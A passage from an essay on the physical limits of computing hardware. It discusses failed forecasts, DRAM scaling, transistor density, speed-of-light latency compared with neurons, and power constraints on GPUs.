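that it will fail too. After ten failures this is 11/12, or 92 per cent. The chance that the next five all fail is 11/16, or 69 per cent. So someone who takes the induction at face value should still expect, with a probability of nearly one in three, that at least one of the next five warnings will be right. The rule also assumes that the warnings resemble each other, and a warning about the size of atoms differs from one about the quality of lenses.

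### Workarounds that came late

A way around a limit may arrive too late for a forecast to come true. DRAM, the main memory in most computers, stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge has to be large enough to detect at the far end of a wire, so the capacitor needs a minimum surface area. Manufacturers kept that area by making capacitors taller as they became narrower, and designs were approaching a height of 100 times the width. DRAM's price and capacity improved exponentially until about 2010 and then almost stalled.

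AI chips in 2026 still rely on DRAM, which manufacturers now stack in layers and place beside the processor. In 2021, optimists reasonably argued that another kind of memory would almost certainly replace it, because demand was so great and physics allows many alternatives, such as switches made from carbon nanotubes. A replacement may still come, but anyone who counted on having it by 2026 would have been wrong.

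Density has also fallen behind forecasts. In 2021, IEEE's roadmap seemed to imply about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028. IBM's "0.7 nm" process, announced only in 2026, would reach two-thirds of that. Clock speeds are the extreme case, since nobody has found a way to restore their growth in the more than twenty years since Dennard scaling ended.

### How much room is left

The better optimistic arguments are based on calculations of how far present machines are from what physics is known to allow, rather than on the record.

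A block of silicon 30 millimetres square and 4 millimetres high, with 100 layers of circuits at the density that the 2021 roadmap implied, would hold about 90 trillion transistors, more than a thousand times as many as an H100. It would still use about 2 billion atoms for each transistor, while DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. Stable structures can therefore be that small, although DNA is far too slow to serve as a computer's main memory.

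A similar comparison applies to the speed of light, which Dettmers listed among the barriers in 2020. Neighbouring neurons take about 5 milliseconds to exchange a signal, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time. Delays across a large data centre are much shorter than those in a brain, so they alone cannot prevent a machine from doing what a brain does.

However, a training run has to finish in months, while a person learns for decades. A person taking one step every 5 milliseconds would complete about 190 billion sequential steps in thirty years. A three-month training run with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's delay of 9 microseconds per step would complete about 880 billion. The two kinds of step are not equivalent, but the comparison suggests that latency allows a training run at least as long a chain of operations as human learning involves.

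Critics of these calculations object to counting atoms. They argue that power already limits GPUs, so extra transistors would have to sit idle unless each one used less energy.

Optimists can partly answer this by pointing out that chips run much more efficiently at lower speeds, which is why the same GPU can use far less power in a laptop than in a desktop computer. Extra transistors are therefore useful even when the power supply is fixed, because designers can run more of them more slowly. But each reduction in speed saves less energy than the last, so eventually the energy per operation has to fall in some other way.
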